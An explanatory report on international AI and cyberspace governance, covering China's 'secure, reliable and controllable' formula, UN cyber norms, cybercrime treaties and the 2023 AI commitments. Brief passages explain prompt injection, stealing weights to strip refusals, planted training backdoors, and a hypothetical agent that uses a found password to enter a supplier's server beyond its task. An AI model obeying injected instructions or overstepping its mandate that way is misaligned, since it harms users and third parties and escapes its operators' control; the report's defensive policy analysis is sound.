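# International cooperation on secure, reliable and controllable AI in cyberspace, and China's part in it

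## What governments mean by secure, reliable and controllable AI

"Secure, reliable and controllable" is the usual English translation of a Chinese policy phrase, *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). The Chinese government uses it to say that artificial intelligence systems should withstand attack, work as intended and stay under human direction. Other governments want much the same but use different words. The UN General Assembly, for instance, has settled on "safe, secure and trustworthy".

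AI models run in cyberspace, the connected networks, computers, software and data that states, firms and people use. Models, attacks and failures cross borders there, so governments have tried to agree on rules, tests and lines of communication. China has a large part in this. It has proposed an international AI organisation, and Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes it and the United States as the two countries building the world's most advanced systems. What such agreements can achieve depends partly on whether the parties mean the same thing by the words in them.

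### The three properties and how each fails

Secure AI resists attack, theft and misuse. The most valuable thing to steal is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. An intruder who copies the weights from a developer's servers can run the model privately, retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and pass it on. The developer may not notice the theft because it still has its model, and nobody can recall the copies. Tampering is harder to spot than theft because someone with access to the training data can plant a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, which ordinary tests will probably miss.

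Reliable AI performs as intended, with a known and acceptable rate of failure. A company can plan around a system that misreads one invoice in a thousand if the errors are always on smudged invoices, but not around a network guard that blocks an intrusion on Monday and lets a near-identical one through on Tuesday, even if the guard's average score is excellent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports consistent gaps of this sort between the abilities that benchmarks (standardised tests) suggest and the real tasks that AI systems complete dependably. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Alibaba and Huawei, all writing in a personal capacity.

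Controllable AI is AI that people can direct, correct, limit and shut down. This matters most for agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps, such as creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. For example, a firm might tell an agent to look for weak points in the firm's own website. If the agent finds a password that also opens a supplier's server and uses it to enter, it has exceeded its instructions, even though nobody attacked it and its work is competent. A loss of control occurs when people cannot readily stop or correct an agent acting outside their direction.

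A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal it, but its developer cannot correct or withdraw the copies. An agent may follow instructions reliably and still be insecure, because it also obeys someone who has stolen its owner's login. The phrases "as intended" and "people can direct" leave open whose intentions count and which people direct the system, and governments disagree about that more than about the engineering.

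### The Chinese formula from 2017 to 2026

Accounts of the formula often begin with 31 October 2018, when the Politburo, the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures the leaders, and lower officials learn the leaders' priorities from the published summary. According to the summary by the state news agency Xinhua, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi Jinping told officials to safeguard "the interests of the people and national security" and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". The instruction is one sentence near the end. Most of the speech is about catching up in AI, and Xi wanted core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands".

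China's State Council had already used the same three words before the session, in its national AI development plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (July 2017). The dangers it listed alongside them were mostly social: job losses, disruption to law and ethics, invasions of privacy, and strain on international norms. The State Council also called for research into AI's effects on national security and state secrets, and for systematic methods of testing AI products. It proposed promoting international AI organisations, eight years before China put forward its own.

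Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that for years, the context in which Chinese leaders used the phrase "secure, reliable and controllable" suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over AI, and hardly the technical safety of the systems. The 2018 speech supports his reading, but the 2017 plan is more mixed.

The phrase later appeared alongside different concerns. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry wrote that AI must always remain under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 repeated the demand. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, called for oversight of AI safety in a passage that also dealt with disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan inferred that the leaders now had large-scale threats to the public in mind. He also noted that an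 official explainer again focused on jobs and privacy, so the evidence was mixed.

The Politburo's second AI session, on 25 April 2025, was more specific. Xi called for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, and in the same sentence referred to "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The newsletter AI Safety in China described this as one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then.

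But Xi also used *kekong* in another sense in the same speech. In a passage about self-reliance and mastering core technologies, he asked for an "autonomously controllable" (*zizhu kekong*) base of chips and software. Control there means that China holds the technology itself and does not depend on others for it. A country could have this kind of control without anyone being able to switch off a misbehaving agent, and vice versa.

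By late 2025, at least one Chinese specialist interpreted "secure, reliable and controllable" as guarding against risks to human survival and keeping AI firmly under human control. China Daily reported this interpretation from a commentary by Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity. Officials continued to use the phrase more generally. At a conference in Wuzhen that November, the vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, applied it to a programme of legal "red lines" for AI, according to China Daily.

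On 17 July 2026, Xi told an international audience in Shanghai that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The full phrase, secure, reliable and controllable, appeared again on 15 September, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he promised safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

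China's wording has barely changed in nine years. It still refers to national security and self-reliance, but it now also refers to human control over AI systems. Without the surrounding text, the phrase therefore does not prove that Beijing worries about rogue AI, or that it worries only about power.

### Translating *anquan*

English separates safety, which is mostly about accidents and harmful side effects, from security, which is about people who mean harm. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and translators have, almost unavoidably, been inconsistent. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "safe, reliable, and controllable", but the same project wrote "secure" a year later. Xinhua's own English had "secure" in July 2026 and "safe" in September. CCPIT's *Nation boosts global AI governance* (2025), posted by a Chinese trade-promotion body, adds a fourth term, "equitable". A reader working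 only from the English might mistake these choices of vocabulary for shifts in policy. Some analysts write "safety/security" where the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

The translation "safety/security" does not show that *anquan* also covers content security, meaning the suppression of politically sensitive material. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) uses this meaning to argue against claims of a Chinese–Western consensus. It describes standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's internet regulator, which require developers to guard against 31 risks and test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, refreshed monthly. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability".

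The researchers also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model named some and spoke favourably of the official ones. One question to three chatbots is a small test, and it cannot isolate the effect of the standards. But the results are consistent with a regulator that often takes a "safe" answer to mean a politically acceptable one.

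Chinese concern about loss of control may still be sincere. Sheehan, whom the critics name as a believer in convergence, had pointed out that the 2024 plenum document dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section from AI safety. The two sides of this argument can both be right, because they are reading different documents that use the same word. Even so, two governments can sign a promise to cooperate on "AI safety" while understanding the term to cover different things.

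### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" at the UN

The General Assembly adopted its phrase in a non-binding resolution, passed without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other states backed the text (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). China was among the co-sponsors (DW, 2024, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*).

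The United Nations text applies the phrase only to AI "in the non-military domain" and covers a system's whole life, from design to decommissioning. Under the full definition, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, systems should be human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, and should protect privacy and respect human rights and international law.

The UN and China both call for reliable AI. The UN phrase uses both "safe" and "secure" where the Chinese has the single word *anquan*, which removes some of the ambiguity. The larger difference is that China's "controllable" describes a power somebody holds over a system, while the UN's "trustworthy" describes what the people affected by it are entitled to expect. Human rights appear only in the UN definition, and human control only in the Chinese formula. A chatbot that a censor can steer perfectly would therefore be controllable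 but not trustworthy. China still co-sponsored the UN text, which suggests that governments can accept large differences in meaning when a text requires nothing of them.

### What AI does in cyberspace

Attackers can steal or alter an AI model. They can also take over an AI agent through "prompt injection", without breaking into the user's computer. They place instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, such as an order to forward the user's files. Because the agent receives both the user's request and the attacker's instructions as text, it may act on either.

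Attackers also use AI. Casper and Mindermann cite a report by the American developer Anthropic that someone had misused its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. They write that scientists broadly expect the much stronger skills of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months, partly through open models with ineffective safeguards. On common benchmarks, open-weight models trail the most capable models by 3 to 12 months, which is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

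Defenders also use AI models to find software flaws so that they can repair them. Casper and Mindermann report that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. Whether this favours defence depends on how quickly the flaws are repaired. Defenders have to write each repair, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that the repair has not reached. Casper and Mindermann therefore call for research into faster patching, especially in critical infrastructure.

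Finally, an agent can do damage that nobody intended, like the one that got into the supplier's server. This may be the most confusing case for governments. Deterrence works on people who choose to attack, and here no one did. But the supplier's engineers see only an intrusion, and if the traffic comes from a rival country, they have good reason to suspect that country's government.

### Why states need each other, and why they hold back

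The clearest reason to cooperate is that damage can cross borders. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argue that no country can contain AI risks through its own regulation and none can escape them. One of their figures supports this less than it appears to. Of the 11,079 cyber incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024, only 322 (about 3 percent) hit more than one member state, and the count covers all cyberattacks, with or without AI. However, the 322 figure leaves out attacks launched from abroad against a single country, so it understates how international the problem is.

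Their point about shared components is stronger. Energy, transport, finance and telecommunications increasingly depend on AI components, and a failure in one sector can spread to the others. Two countries that run the same software share its flaws, and a repair made in one protects the other.

Governments also fear that a rival will gain from their caution. Careful testing takes time, and a government that would accept the delay if its competitor did too has little reason to accept it alone. If it cannot see what the competitor is doing, it will tend to "assume the worst", as Sheehan puts it. Each side then hurries because it believes the other is hurrying. Sheehan recommends regular contact, which he does not think requires trust. Officials who have worked seriously on a danger can usually tell whether their counterparts have too, although this does not guarantee how the counterparts will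 act.

Secrecy quickly becomes an obstacle to cooperation. Testing whether a model can evade its operator requires some idea of how it would do so, and Sheehan concedes that the line between testing for an ability and building it is sometimes fine. His rule of thumb is to share a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody yet knows how to measure either quantity that precisely. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, but Sheehan observed in 2024 that AI safety had no comparable technology to share.

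Rivalry also shapes what each side thinks the talks are for. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say export controls and "zero-sum" thinking have reduced the room for cooperation, and Xi made a similar complaint about overstretching national security. Sheehan wants American chip controls excluded from the talks entirely, arguing that safety work done as a bargaining concession will be half-hearted. Beijing's pursuit of "autonomously controllable" chips has a similar rationale to Washington's controls, since each government treats dependence on the other as a danger.

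Political differences limit even technical cooperation. If a regulator's idea of *anquan* includes silencing dissent, better methods for testing and steering a model's answers may also help that regulator censor. Sheehan accepts that much of Chinese AI regulation conflicts with American values on free speech, but still thinks China's system for registering and testing models is worth studying.

Casper and Mindermann propose getting round these obstacles through "areas of mutual interest", research that competitors can share without giving up much. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. The comparison fits accidents better than attacks. States spy on and sabotage each other's networks, and a government that does so may prefer that some flaws stay unfixed, whereas neither manufacturer wants to be able to bring down the other's aircraft.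 States should therefore find it easier to agree on AI agents that cause harm nobody intended than on their own use of AI as a weapon.

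## Rules for cyberspace before the AI agreements, and China's case for sovereignty

Governments argued over cyberattacks for about 25 years before they negotiated over AI. The rules they agreed on also apply to AI, because AI models are software. China came to the AI talks with a doctrine it had already developed for the internet.

### From a proposed ban to eleven norms

Russia brought the subject to the UN in the *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, in which its ambassador, Lavrov, passed on a warning from the foreign minister, Igor Ivanov. Ivanov feared "information wars", in which one country would damage another's information systems while protecting its own. He thought information weapons might prove as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. Under a draft resolution sent with the letter, states would give their views on banning the most dangerous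 information weapons and on setting up an international centre to watch for threats.

Five weeks later, Russia introduced a draft with a milder aim in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. It asked states to consider legal regimes that would "secure" global networks, according to the United Nations' *In progress at UNHQ* (1998). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote and passed another on the subject every year afterwards, according to the Cyber Policy Portal's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications*.

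The detailed work went to groups of governmental experts, small panels of officials who can publish recommendations only if every member agrees. According to a draft circulated by the United Nations (2021), there had been six groups since 2003 but only three agreed reports, in 2010, 2013 and 2015. The sixth group was still working, so two of the first five had ended without one. The 2013 group settled a major question by accepting that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers.

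Experts from twenty states, including China, Russia and the United States, recommended eleven norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Norms are rules of conduct that states say they will follow but that are not legally binding. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the report. The experts only "noted" a separate code of conduct for information security that China, Russia and four Central Asian states had proposed.

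In 2018 the Assembly set up another group of experts, this time from 25 states, and an open-ended working group, which Russia and its partners proposed and any UN member could join. Each group reached agreement in 2021. A second working group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, then met until July 2025 and handed over to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026.

### The norms that matter most for AI

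None of the eleven norms mentions AI. They concern "information and communications technologies", the UN's term for computers and networks, and some fit AI better than others.

Critical infrastructure has the firmest protection. A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. It should also protect its own critical infrastructure. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) gives hospitals, power, water, finance and elections as examples. The norm against damaging infrastructure clearly covers a government that sends an AI agent to shut down a foreign power station, but it hardly covers a company's agent that shuts one down while pursuing a harmless goal, because no state conducted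 or knowingly supported the act.

The norm on help is more useful in that second case. A state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to stop malicious activity coming from its own territory. The norm is written for malicious acts, but the procedure the experts added in 2021 can start before anyone knows the cause. The affected state notifies the state from which the activity seems to come. That state acknowledges the message, which does not mean it accepts the accusation, and helps find out what happened. It is not expected to monitor every network in the country or guarantee a result. Engineers dealing with a runaway AI agent would want roughly this procedure, but much faster than diplomats usually work.

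Under the supply-chain norm, states should take reasonable steps to keep products trustworthy and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and "harmful hidden functions". The 2021 experts suggested independent certification and measures against backdoors. A behaviour planted in a model during training is a hidden function in this sense, but a certifier cannot read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. The term "malicious tools" is harder to apply, because the experts gave no test for when a model that finds software flaws counts as one.

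Finally, states should encourage the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share what they know about remedies. The experts proposed legal protection for researchers who look for flaws, and rules to guide how officials handle vulnerabilities and to curb their sale. But they did not say that a government must disclose the flaws its own intelligence services find. That omission mattered less when finding flaws took scarce human experts. A government with a strong model can now build up a large private stock of flaws and still comply with the norm if it encourages everyone else to report theirs.

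### Why the norms were hard to enforce

A state that breaks a norm faces no penalty, and no body has the power to rule that it did. The 2015 experts wrote that norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. Each state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical and whether to report on its own compliance.

A government that wants to hold another to account for a cyberattack must first show who carried it out. Attackers routinely work through machines in third countries, so the experts warned that the origin of an attack may not be enough to attribute it to a state. They also said that accusers should substantiate their accusations, but not how much evidence is enough or who should judge it. An accused government can always reply that it has seen too little, and the accuser may prefer losing the argument to revealing how its intelligence services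 know.

The 2015 group acknowledged that developing countries might not be able to carry out the norms until they had acquired the capacity. For example, a government without a working emergency response team can do little about an attack that passes through its networks, even if it wants to.

The UN described a steadily worsening threat. In 2015 the experts thought that the use of these technologies in future conflicts between states was "becoming more likely". Six years later they found that malicious incidents, by states and others, had grown in scope, scale, severity and sophistication. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states noted that such technologies had already been used in conflicts in different regions. Diplomats negotiated the wording of these assessments, which are not counts of attacks, and nobody knows how many attacks there would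 have been without the norms. The norms may have restrained some governments, and they give victims agreed terms in which to complain. Still, the claim that they have made cyberspace calmer conflicts with the assessments of the bodies that wrote and reaffirmed them.

States disagreed about which binding rules cyberspace should have. The United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) collects what delegations said when they adopted the working group's final report. Cuba wanted legally binding obligations but rejected any attempt to apply the laws of war to cyberspace, arguing that this would tacitly accept armed conflict there. Australia and Brazil regretted that the report said so little about those laws. Egypt called the loss of a dedicated group on international law "very alarming". Because the working group needed consensus, the language states disagreed on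 was the easiest to cut. Global Partners Digital's *Consensus at what cost?* (2025) welcomed the permanent forum as a major achievement but judged that what was given up for it raised serious concerns.

The practical results were modest and probably more durable. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* lists a global directory of contact points, where governments can look up whom to call, and a template for messages between them. In March 2025 the chair ran exercises in which states practised using the directory.

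### What China means by cyber sovereignty

China has set out its position mainly at the World Internet Conference, an annual meeting in Wuzhen that the country's internet regulator and the Zhejiang provincial government launched in November 2014. Near the end of the first meeting, someone slid a draft declaration that affirmed each nation's right to govern the internet within its borders under the guests' hotel doors overnight. Some guests objected, and the organisers did not mention the text on the final day.

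Xi Jinping made the case himself at the second meeting, in 2015. He named four principles (respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order) and called for a "community with a shared future in cyberspace". The World Internet Conference, now an international organisation, explains the phrase more bluntly than Xi did in its ten-year review, *A Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace*. The review argues that cyberspace is not an ungoverned global common, and that all countries should govern it together, with equal rights, rather than let "hegemonic powers" set its order.

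China's 2017 International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace derived cyber sovereignty from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. It said that countries should respect one another's choice of how to develop and regulate the internet, and that none should seek hegemony or interfere in another's internal affairs. The strategy opposed an arms race in cyberspace but also promised to speed up building China's own cyber force.

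The Global Initiative on Data Security followed in September 2020, a month after Washington widened its campaign to keep Chinese companies out of American and allied networks. China asked states not to damage one another's critical infrastructure, steal important data, or take data stored in another country without permission. It also asked companies not to install backdoors. Much of this repeats the UN norms, but China was also answering the American charge that Chinese equipment was unsafe. Critics doubted the promise about backdoors because China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work.

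The doctrine is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Servers, cables and companies are all on some state's territory, and a government must be able to regulate them to protect the people who depend on them. Under the UN norms, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts, which it can hardly prevent without authority over the networks there. In 2015 the American and British experts, along with all the others, accepted that sovereignty applies to states' conduct online and to the infrastructure within their borders.

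The case for sovereignty is also about who writes the rules. If governments do not, the companies that own the technology will, and most of those were American when Xi spoke. Chinese scholars now apply the same reasoning to AI. In *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise rule-making while developing countries have little voice. They concede that many of those countries have lacked the motivation and awareness to take part, which weakens the charge that others shut them out. But a small country whose citizens all use foreign platforms does live under rules it had no part in making, and the European Union's talk of "technological sovereignty" comes from a similar worry.

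Authority over a network does not entitle a state to do anything it likes with it, and the doctrine of sovereignty offers nothing to citizens whose complaint is against the state. Critics say the doctrine shelters censorship, and the conference's own review supports them by listing stronger "content management" among the ways China has put sovereignty into practice. The review also cites Russia's Stable Runet Act, a law meant to let Russia run its part of the internet separately, as a sign that the idea is spreading. In 2015, while Xi was recommending openness, the conference's organisers refused entry to reporters from *The New York Times* and some other American outlets. Amnesty International urged technology companies to boycott the event.

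China replies that every country has the right to choose its own way of managing the internet, that freedom online depends on order, and that outsiders who object are interfering in internal affairs, which the UN Charter forbids. This reply has some force against anyone who treats American practice as the neutral starting point. But it leaves out part of what China's expert agreed to in the 2015 United Nations report. The paragraph that requires states to respect sovereignty also requires them to respect and protect human rights, and one of the report's eleven norms names freedom of expression. The World Internet Conference cites this and other UN expert reports as proof of an international consensus on sovereignty, but they are equally good evidence of a consensus on these rights.

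The doctrine also affects who helps make the rules. China prefers multilateral rule-making, in which states decide, to multistakeholder rule-making, in which companies, engineers and civil society share the work. At the working group's last session in 2025, Digital Watch recorded Chinese concern about "politicized" non-governmental organisations, while other delegations wanted to admit more of them. Australia and Brazil both regretted that the final report did not do more to include these organisations.

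### Two treaties on cybercrime

States have written two treaties with binding rules for cyberspace, both on crime. The older is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, adopted in 2001. Its parties must outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to preserve and intercept electronic evidence, and help one another's investigators. Countries outside Europe can join. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties, including the United States, and another 13 states invited to join.

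Its formal reach is wider than its practical effect on police work. At the end of 2025, only 54 percent of states broadly had specific legal powers to secure electronic evidence, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Many states still relied on general search laws written for physical searches.

Russia helped to prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it, and China never joined. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* traces Russia's refusal to one article that Russian officials thought infringed their country's sovereignty. Alexander Seger, a former Council of Europe official, says they misread it. Russia then wrote a replacement and first presented it in 2016 at a forum of security chiefs under the auspices of the FSB, its domestic intelligence service. In 2019 it won a UN General Assembly resolution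 to start negotiations. The Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in December 2024. It is much narrower than Russia had asked for, with no offences of extremism, subversion or discrediting the authorities.

The provisions of the UN Convention against Cybercrime resemble those of the Budapest Convention. Parties must outlaw hacking, fraud and similar offences, be able to intercept a suspect's traffic in real time, and share electronic evidence. Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) reports that the convention also sets up a round-the-clock contact network and is the first treaty to make it an offence to spread intimate images without consent.

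Human-rights groups worry about the difference in the range of cases covered. States must share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the convention defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no computer was involved. A government that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could therefore ask another country for the private messages of a journalist who had insulted him. The other country may refuse if it suspects political persecution, and Budapest has a similar exception. This protects the journalist if the country holding the messages cares about press freedom, but not if both governments dislike the journalist, although two such governments could probably have cooperated without a treaty.

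Supporters say the UN convention benefits countries that had no part in writing the Budapest rules. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, describes "genuine opportunities" for cooperation and notes that signatories came from rival camps. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea signed in Hanoi in October 2025, as did France, Britain, Australia and the European Union. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that Germany and Canada followed in mid-2026, and India, Norway and the Netherlands in September. The camps overlap a good deal, since many European states belong to the Budapest Convention and have also signed the UN one. The United States belongs to Budapest but has not signed the UN convention.

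A binding treaty can still leave a state nearly as free as a norm does, because the state can sign without ratifying, or ratify while rejecting some provisions. The same research network expected that the 40 ratifications needed to bring the UN cybercrime convention into force "should not take long". *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that the convention had 96 signatories and three ratifications by 4 December 2026. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, and all three opted out of the clause that would let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. Qatar also rejected three articles, including the one on intimate images, as contrary to Islamic law and its social values.

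China and Russia already want to add a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the proposals that governments submitted during 2026. China would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Under its proposal, firms that supply advertising, payments or technical support could also be held liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft is broader and covers extremism, "historical content" and the criminal use of AI, with a catch-all clause for other harmful acts.

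Some of the problems behind these drafts are real, above all the online fraud that has hurt people across Africa and Asia. But Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention is neutral about technology, so it already covers fraud committed with an AI-generated voice. Britain wants proof that both the convention and other international agreements leave a gap before anyone writes new offences, and the EU, Norway and New Zealand have urged similar restraint. China's proposed AI offence would fill a gap, but it would depend on whether a statement is false, and in many countries the government has a strong interest in how that is decided. States have not yet agreed how far civil-society groups may take part in the convention's meetings. They are due to consider in January 2027 whether to negotiate a protocol.

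## The first international commitments on AI, 2023–2024

Governments had agreed on general principles for AI before 2023. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note by American international lawyers, recounts that the G20 group of large economies adopted some in 2019 and that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. As the technology advanced, four more texts appeared within six weeks in the autumn of 2023, and the UN added three in 2024. All seven are voluntary. The Council of Europe went further in May 2024 with a convention that requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the note, it was the first binding international agreement on AI.

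### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). No other country signed it, because China was stating its own position.

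Parts of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, would have fitted easily into a Western document of the same month. It calls on governments to sort AI systems by risk and test them accordingly. It also calls on developers to keep AI under human control at all times and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

Other parts of the Initiative extend cyber sovereignty to AI. Those who supply AI products to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". For a foreign company selling a chatbot in China, those laws include the 2023 rules on generative AI, which forbid content that damages "the national image". The Initiative refers to "the rights and interests of humanity" but does not use the term "human rights".

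China also used the Initiative to object to American policy without naming the United States. It said every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its "social system", and opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. American export controls on chips are the obvious target. China also called for developing countries to get a larger say and more help, and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

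The Initiative makes two requests that conflict, and it does not reconcile them. China wanted developers to keep AI under human control but also to share it on open-source terms, which means giving up control of the copies. The people who download a model may still control it, but hardly in the sense that a worried government would want.

Nothing follows from a breach. The Initiative has no parties other than China and no procedure for complaints.

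### The Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks after Xi's speech, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), a text it had not written. The other countries included the United States, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later.

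The declaration is mainly about "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The signatories wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Apart from a mention of disinformation, the passage on frontier risks does not discuss political content. At Bletchley at least, China put its name to a concern about misuse and loss of control, which is useful evidence of what it means by *anquan*.

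The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies in response, and to meet again in 2024. They also said that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But states need to act only "as appropriate", and their approaches may differ with national circumstances, so a government could do nothing and claim to have complied. Nobody monitors compliance, and there is no penalty for failing to comply.

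A smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not China or any Chinese company. China therefore helped describe the danger but did not take part when governments and developers discussed testing models, which would have involved showing one another what those models could do.

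The summit also had practical results. The UK government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. It had also launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body to test models and study their risks.

### The G7 code for developers

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders welcomed a set of principles and a code of conduct from the "Hiroshima process", which Japan had started as that year's chair. The code is for companies and other organisations that develop advanced AI, and it is much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration.

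The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), reproduced by AGORA, lists eleven actions. Under the code, developers should test models at several points before release, using outside testers as well as their own staff. Among other things, they should check whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or copy itself. They should keep model weights in a secure environment, limit access to them, and watch for theft by insiders. After release, they should publish what the model can and cannot do and share information about incidents.

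At first, companies faced no consequences for ignoring the code. The G7 had promised monitoring tools, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a framework for companies to report on each of the eleven actions. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. When the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version in May 2026, more than 50 organisations promised to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school.

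OECD staff check that an organisation has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not verify the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD may remove an organisation from its website if the organisation gives false information or acts against its own report. The Hiroshima code's sanction is therefore the loss of a listing, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement of the organisation nor a certification that it complies.

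### The guidelines for secure AI development

In late November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* jointly with CISA, the American cyber agency, and partners from 16 other countries, including Japan, Nigeria, Chile, Israel and Singapore. China was not among them. Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. CISA (2023) stressed that the guidelines applied to all AI systems, not only frontier models.

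The British announcement, the NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security*, includes a description of the guidelines as a "historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting their customers. This overstates their force, since no developer has to sign anything. The agencies offer the guidelines "as is" and accept no liability for their use. A company that ignores them breaks no rule, but customers and regulators can now compare its practices with a public standard.

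The main principle is "secure by design", which puts responsibility on the provider because users usually cannot see the system's risks. The agencies divide the work into four stages of a system's life.

Designers can assume that prompt injection, such as an attacker's instructions hidden in an email, will sometimes succeed, and limit the damage in advance. The agencies recommend restricting the actions an AI component can trigger, with fail-safes outside the model if necessary. For example, an agent that sorts invoices might be allowed to open them, but not to delete files or send anything outside the company.

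**Development.** Developers take data, software and often whole models from other people, and an attacker may have tampered with any of these. They should use verified suppliers, record where their training data came from, and keep cryptographic hashes of important files. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. A developer can compare hashes to check that a downloaded model is the one the supplier published. Comparing hashes does not help if somebody corrupted the training data before the supplier calculated the hash.

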